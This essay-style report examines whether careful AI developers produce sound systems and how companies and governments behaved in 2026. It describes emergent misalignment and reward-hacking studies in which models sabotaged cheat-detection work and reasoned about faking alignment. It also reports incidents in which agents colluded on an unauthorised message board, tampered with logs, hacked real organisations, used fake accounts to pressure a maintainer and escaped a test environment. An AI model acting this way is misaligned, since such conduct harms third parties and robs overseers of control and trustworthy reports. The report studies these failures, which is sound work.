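| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company's management | Notice the danger, pause, fix the flaw before the lead runs out | A less careful rival gets there first |
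| Karnofsky's playbook | Enough people at leading companies to take basic precautions | Make early AIs safe enough, then use them to align stronger ones | Other measures may make up for it, while AI is still weak enough to correct |

Only Greenblatt's Plan C depends mainly on the first project caring about safety, and it sets aside the least time of the plans in the table that set aside any. The two kinds of agreement between governments require much less goodwill from AI companies, because inspectors can check what the companies do. But these agreements require more from governments, which would have to enforce the rules for years and then give up some of their new powers.

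Several plans begin with the same work. Plan A, Plan S and the MIRI agreement all require governments to know where the chips are, and every plan is safer if thieves cannot copy the AI. Because no government is ready for the full agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with measures that let countries see more of what others are doing. Supporters of Plan A and Plan S disagree mainly over whether to train better AIs while a deal lasts, but they would not have to settle this until inspectors had shown whether they could enforce a deal.

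## Tests and incidents: do careful developers get systems without serious flaws?

Any plan that relies on a careful first project assumes that careful developers build sound systems, or at least find and fix the flaws in time. Today's AIs provide a partial test of this assumption. The companies that build them employ alignment researchers and test their models before release, but experiments and incidents keep revealing unintended faults. It is harder to say whether these faults are serious, because that depends on what they would do in a much more powerful system.

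### How a narrow fault spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary coding help and got code with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. Some of its answers to the eight questions said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions.

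Insecure code alone did not cause this, because the model stayed aligned almost all the time when the users in the training data asked for the same code for a computer security class. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

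No careful developer would choose such training data. A November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, used training closer to normal practice. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the tests that check a program. The researchers gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew the model could cheat on.

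After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be aligned.

Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. This may be worse than complete failure, since a developer who tested only conversations would think the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise worked much better. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This fits Betley's classroom result. In both cases the model seems to generalise from what its behaviour implies about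 its character, and permission changes what the behaviour implies. Anthropic said it had begun to use this method in training Claude.

Later studies found easier ways to produce the effect and to undo it. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, including a model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI), which is tiny by current standards. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore alignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer to a given question would be afterwards. If that holds for larger models, developers could look in advance for the questions likely to draw misaligned answers.

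### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the safety group Redwood Research found. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent recognised what the others were doing as malicious and refused to take part.

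The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises. This is close to Bengio's warning about agents that take over the source of their reward. The incident also counts against plans in which AIs guard one another, such as Plan A, because these agents found each other and cooperated when they should have been isolated.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and let outsiders investigate. According to beSpacific's copy of their report (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at the company. That is a short time for an incident with 1,200 participants. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

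Another case from the same month involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking ability the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

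On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* gives a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

The test conditions explain some of this. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. The testers also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they thought alignment training made that instruction unnecessary.

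AISI's follow-up investigation, published in October, makes these excuses less convincing. When the investigators replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. So the model could recognise the harm and still attack, and asking it only about its values would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

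Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be true, and a developer can't easily separate them, because an aligned model and one that behaves well only when it's watched act the same in a test they recognise.

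Anthropic had also found incidents of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic first wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from this claim, as Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

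These incidents involved ordinary mistakes, such as broken exercises and a wrong network setting, and required no bad intentions at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI. Even a careful project will make some mistakes like these, so its AI has to behave acceptably when they happen.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to think that misalignment in its models of July 2026 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The models probably had no strong hidden abilities. Severe misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour would probably have shown up in tests. If a model did try to cause harm, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Even so, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

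METR's best guess, based mainly on what the models could not do, was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But the reviewers called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

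A model's limited ability is easier to establish than its alignment because it is easier to observe. If a model keeps making poor decisions in long projects, it probably could not carry out a long, complicated plot. Evidence of alignment is weaker because a misaligned model might produce the same evidence on purpose. Anthropic concedes part of this in its report, which lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

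Even the evidence about ability has gaps. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this view partly on poor choices the model made in an open-ended research task and partly on information from Anthropic.

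The October review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A deeper investigation might have found the safeguards to be better or worse than they looked. The credit the outside reviewers give Anthropic, one of the leading safety-minded companies, is mostly for an AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, is harsher. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says it is partly luck that the company has not had an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

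### How often agents cheat

Some developers' models are worse than others', so flaws don't depend only on how hard AI is to align. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on everyday tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 simulated workplaces, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

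These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash figures as reported by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
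| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

So developers can greatly reduce cheating. The model with the best score came from a company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face four months before the model's release. Between the attack and the release, the company also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. But scores for Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so knowing who developed a model is not a reliable way to predict how it will behave.

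Low rates still add up. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

At 4.1% it is over 98%. This hardly matters if each case is a deleted file, but it would matter a great deal if one of the tasks were to train the next AI. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem is not limited to Gray Swan's scenarios.

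The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the usual reason for worrying about such small offences. Anthropic's 2025 experiment supports this, since learning to cheat made its model worse in other ways. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study of August 2026 found the same pattern. But the 2025 experiment also produced a model that cheated almost all the time with much less of the wider misalignment. We therefore can't infer from a model's cheating rate how it would behave with real power, and a company that trained only against cheating might lower that rate without fixing any deeper problem.

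### Letting AIs do the repairs

If AIs could find and fix flaws themselves, a careful project would need less time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, invented a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again.

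The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that gained nothing on one test scored zero overall. They also kept one test hidden from the AIs and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

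The AIs made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison makes the AIs look better than they are, because the people submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a company can afford many attempts.

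Another experiment is more relevant to a takeoff because it used a slightly weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of Karnofsky's hope that early AIs will help make their successors safe. The experiment covered only the ten problems, and the score came from automated audits.

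Chen and colleagues found that the AI researchers sometimes cheated too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance ("it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", one wrote). In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

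The method needs a test for each problem, so it can't fix failures that no one has thought of. Fixing known problems faster therefore does little to meet one of Soares's conditions, that researchers foresee every lethal problem early enough. Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of work to slow down as AIs take on longer jobs. A fault that appears only after days of work takes days to observe, so an AI researcher can no longer try hundreds of ideas.

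### Telling real solutions from false ones

When a problem has no good test, somebody has to judge whether a proposed solution is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could make automated alignment research fail even if the AIs doing it are not sabotaging anything, because their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. The developers would then be confident that the next AI was aligned when it wasn't, and would not know to stop.

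TASTE, a test that Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published in August 2026, measures part of this skill. An AI picks the better of two safety research proposals, and the researchers compare its choice with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models. Two scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

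With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the best result among several models. So the August result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results don't necessarily mean that newer models are worse. More importantly, these models have improved greatly at mathematics and coding since the summer, with no sign of a similar improvement here.

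Soares thinks the leading organisation's managers must be able to tell real alignment solutions from false ones. TASTE suggests they can't yet leave this to an AI, and that people are only moderately good at it. As a toy example, suppose one safety proposal in ten works, and a reviewer judges each proposal correctly 77% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts 77 of the 100 good ones and 207 of the 900 bad ones, so only 27% of the accepted proposals work. If the reviewer is right 60% of the time, only 14% of them work. These percentages would stay the same if AIs produced ten times as many proposals.

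Real organisations can do better than this, because they can run experiments on the proposals a reviewer accepts. TASTE also measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal works, which could make human judgement look better or worse than it is. If the experts share a blind spot, a reviewer with a perfect score would have it too.

### Catching flaws while they are survivable

Optimists can point out that nobody has permanently lost control of an AI. Investigators found out what happened in each of these incidents, and the companies published much of it. Anthropic's experiment revealed an easy remedy that few people would have guessed, and the best new models seldom cheat on Gray Swan's tasks. This is what LeCun and Christiano would expect if AI improves gradually.

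But the repairs took time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. That is reassuring about the kind of incident it was looking for, but Claude did the second stage of the search and could have missed types of misbehaviour it tends to overlook. A seven-month delay does little harm with present models. But in *AI 2040*'s default path, expert-level AI becomes superintelligence in two months, so with the same delay the transition would be over before anyone noticed the problem.

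The optimistic case is also based only on the flaws that people have found. If a model had successfully hidden a flaw, the record would look the same. Current models don't seem able to hide much for long, but their successors may be.

On balance, the evidence favours the optimists about today's AIs, but it is much less informative about transformative ones. Care clearly helps, but so far mainly because developers have repaired faults after they appeared. A project that may get only one chance has to predict faults, and the record of such predictions is poor. AISI's testers, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than they anticipated. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict a new model's failures from those of earlier generations. Developers could check such a predictor against existing models, but it is so far only a proposal.

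## The conduct of companies and governments

A fault discovered late does less damage if the company that finds it is willing to stop. Nearly every hopeful plan for the transition depends on some company or government stopping or giving up something else it values, such as a lead, a profitable product or the right to decide alone. The organisations most likely to build transformative AI first have already made promises of this kind, and some have become harder to keep.

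### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it was worried that the last stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The company would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

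A company that kept this promise would help the leader instead of competing with it, which would give the leader more time for safety. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project deserved help, and the suggested trigger works badly in a close race. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of two evenly matched companies builds AGI within two years. If "success" means building AGI first, each company has a 40% chance, so neither reaches the trigger. If it means building AGI at all, both may reach the trigger together, and it would be unclear which should stop competing.

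The promise to stop and assist a rival was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, therefore lists the promise among the commitments that survived. Publishing the promise does not guarantee that OpenAI will keep it, however. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reports that they no longer include stepping aside for a rival. The company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

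In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is for no one to have the ring. This could be an argument against the old clause, since helping one project to win would give that project the power he describes. Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western project for a similar reason. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing.

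### The September proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then.

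He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, as some banks do for their supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a local strategy, because one group can carry it out, while the third step is close to a unanimous strategy. The local step does not slow anything down, because evaluators can verify that a company is keeping to a limit only after somebody has set one.

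Other executives quickly agreed in part. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called access for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said much more vaguely that AI development needed to slow down.

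Altman and Amodei differed most on that last point. Competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back better products as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and thought they would need government support. Altman was right about anything a company does by itself, since antitrust law does not stop OpenAI from delaying its own model. But if each company will slow down only when it expects the others to, as in the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies need a way to reassure each other. They could do this by discussing release dates, but antitrust lawyers warn against such discussions.

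The American government showed little interest in helping to slow AI development. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, and adding that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". President Trump also pushed back against a slowdown. On 29 September he instead had the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI sign a White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

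*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. None of these layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

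### What had happened by December

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge fairly quickly, giving a METR team employee-like access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the news site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

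Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Its other large arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, is in slight tension with this principle. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes there that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

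OpenAI followed in November with a more limited effort, a pilot with four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AIs scheme against their developers, are to spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

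Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

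OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but does not think it meets Altman's September pledge. That seems right, because assessors who need permission to talk to most staff do not have "employee-like" access.

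| Proposal | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Working there since October, free to publish |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Short pilots with narrower access |
| Internal checks and board oversight | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Separate proposals from Amodei and OpenAI |
| American legislation | An outline by Amodei, with five principles |
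| Coordination with China | A hotline for incidents, and talks |

The rows for measures that would slow development contain the least. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that includes a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

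### When safety had a price

OpenAI has made commercial sacrifices for safety at least twice. On 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Sceptics had some reason to doubt that an alignment test could stop a release at a leading company, and this is good evidence that it can. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the visible delay was perhaps a month or two.

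In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion from private investors at the time, which makes the postponement look like less of a sacrifice.

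Other evidence is less flattering. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. Acting on those warnings would probably have set the company back less than the pause that followed. The company seems to have been more willing to accept setbacks for safety after an embarrassing public failure than before one. That is a poor habit for the first transformative AI project, which might not survive any such failure.

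Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Its draft prospectus for investors shows mixed motives. Basu reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

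On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. This went further than either company had gone before. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

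The suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of p (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 1/p. A model that averages 1/8 scores 8, and lower is better. The score takes little computation and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But developers also improve agents by reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity score, and a company could keep its model above that minimum while its agents became much more dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

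*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes two of the people most likely to run the first project, who write that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. If they are right, good intentions and a perfectly aligned system are not enough for a benign outcome.

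### Leaving or staying

Some employees have concluded that the leading companies can't be trusted to do this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September rather than contribute to a race with OpenAI to build systems that people may not be able to control. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the best-known response from inside the company, and he largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He and Coxon disagree about whether a worried person can do more good inside the company or outside it.

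By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well. According to Digital Market Reports, Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

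Leaving can have an effect. The public agreement among AI executives came within days of Coxon's resignation, though the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed them and nobody can say how much the resignation added. A departure also deprives the company of a skilled worker and gives the public a witness who no longer has a job there to lose, but each person can leave only once. Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a few concerned people inside a leading company. If they all followed Bengio's advice and left, that company would move to Plan E, where almost nobody acts.

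Amodei makes the fullest case for staying at the front. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can change how others build it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He thinks a company has more of this influence when it leads, but admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

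Outside evaluation is a fair test of the theory that Anthropic's example would spread, and it did spread, though in a weaker form. Anthropic pledged to allow outside evaluation, Altman copied the pledge almost immediately, and the practice became part of the White House accord. Two months later OpenAI had outside evaluators in its offices.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed along with its safety practices. If even the best practices are far from adequate, encouraging both does more harm than good. He also points to Amodei's concession in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company in second place. This weakens the argument for leading more than the argument for taking part. A company that stayed a few months behind would lose some influence over its rivals' habits but would put less pressure on them to hurry.

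Amodei has other reasons, chiefly that authoritarian states must not build transformative AI first and that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As with OpenAI's old clause, only the company can judge whether that condition has been met.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but much of what they have reportedly agreed on appears only in officials' remarks.

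| When | What | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A hotline for reporting AI incidents | Written, in a White House fact sheet |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | An American announcement |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
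| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks |

The November entries come from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released afterwards. The agreement may still be real, since governments often settle things privately before they write them down. But without a text, neither side has anything to point to when the other seems to be breaking the agreement.

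Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring testing before release would be harder, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The military agreement, if it holds, is near the easy end of his list. Nothing announced so far goes as far as required testing, let alone the inspections that Plan A in *AI 2040* would need.

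The hotline is still worth having, because a government that sees another country's rogue AI attacking its networks needs to find out quickly whether anyone ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles until 1972. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right, a nine-year wait between a hotline and an agreement limiting AI would be too long.

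### Whose intentions count as good

A public quarrel in November 2026 suggests that "well-intentioned" is harder to define than most writers on the first project assume. On November 25, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

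Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Rivalry probably made the exchange harsher, since each company gains if the public thinks the other can't be trusted with the future. But Altman already held his position before the exchange. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reports that in early November he argued against surrendering decisions to AI.

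Two projects that both want people to flourish can still disagree about how much authority to give AI. One would let a thoroughly tested AI overrule human governments because it expects the AI to make better decisions, while the other would keep humans in charge even if they decided worse. Each could build an AI that did exactly what its developers intended, and the resulting worlds would be very different. The usual standard for a benign outcome doesn't settle this disagreement, because it rules out an AI that seizes lasting control but gives less guidance on one that people willingly put in charge. Amodei's distinction helps with cars but is harder to apply to an AI that sets interest rates or, as in the last stage of *AI 2040*, has the final say over launching nuclear weapons.

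Yudkowsky used the term "philosophical failure" for successfully building the wrong thing. At least one of these two projects would be failing this way in the other's opinion, and people who are sure of their own good intentions may be slower than others to notice such a failure.

### How much present conduct predicts

Keeping a cheap promise is weak evidence about an expensive one, but breaking a cheap promise is strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a company a 50% chance of being the sort that would stop at the decisive moment. A company of that sort would shelve a badly misaligned model today 95% of the time. One that would not stop later might still shelve it 70% of the time, to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. If the company shelves the model, the observer's estimate rises to

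0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 58%.

If the company releases the model anyway, the estimate falls to about 14%. Based on these numbers, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is mildly encouraging, but the report that OpenAI's executives ignored earlier warnings might well outweigh it.

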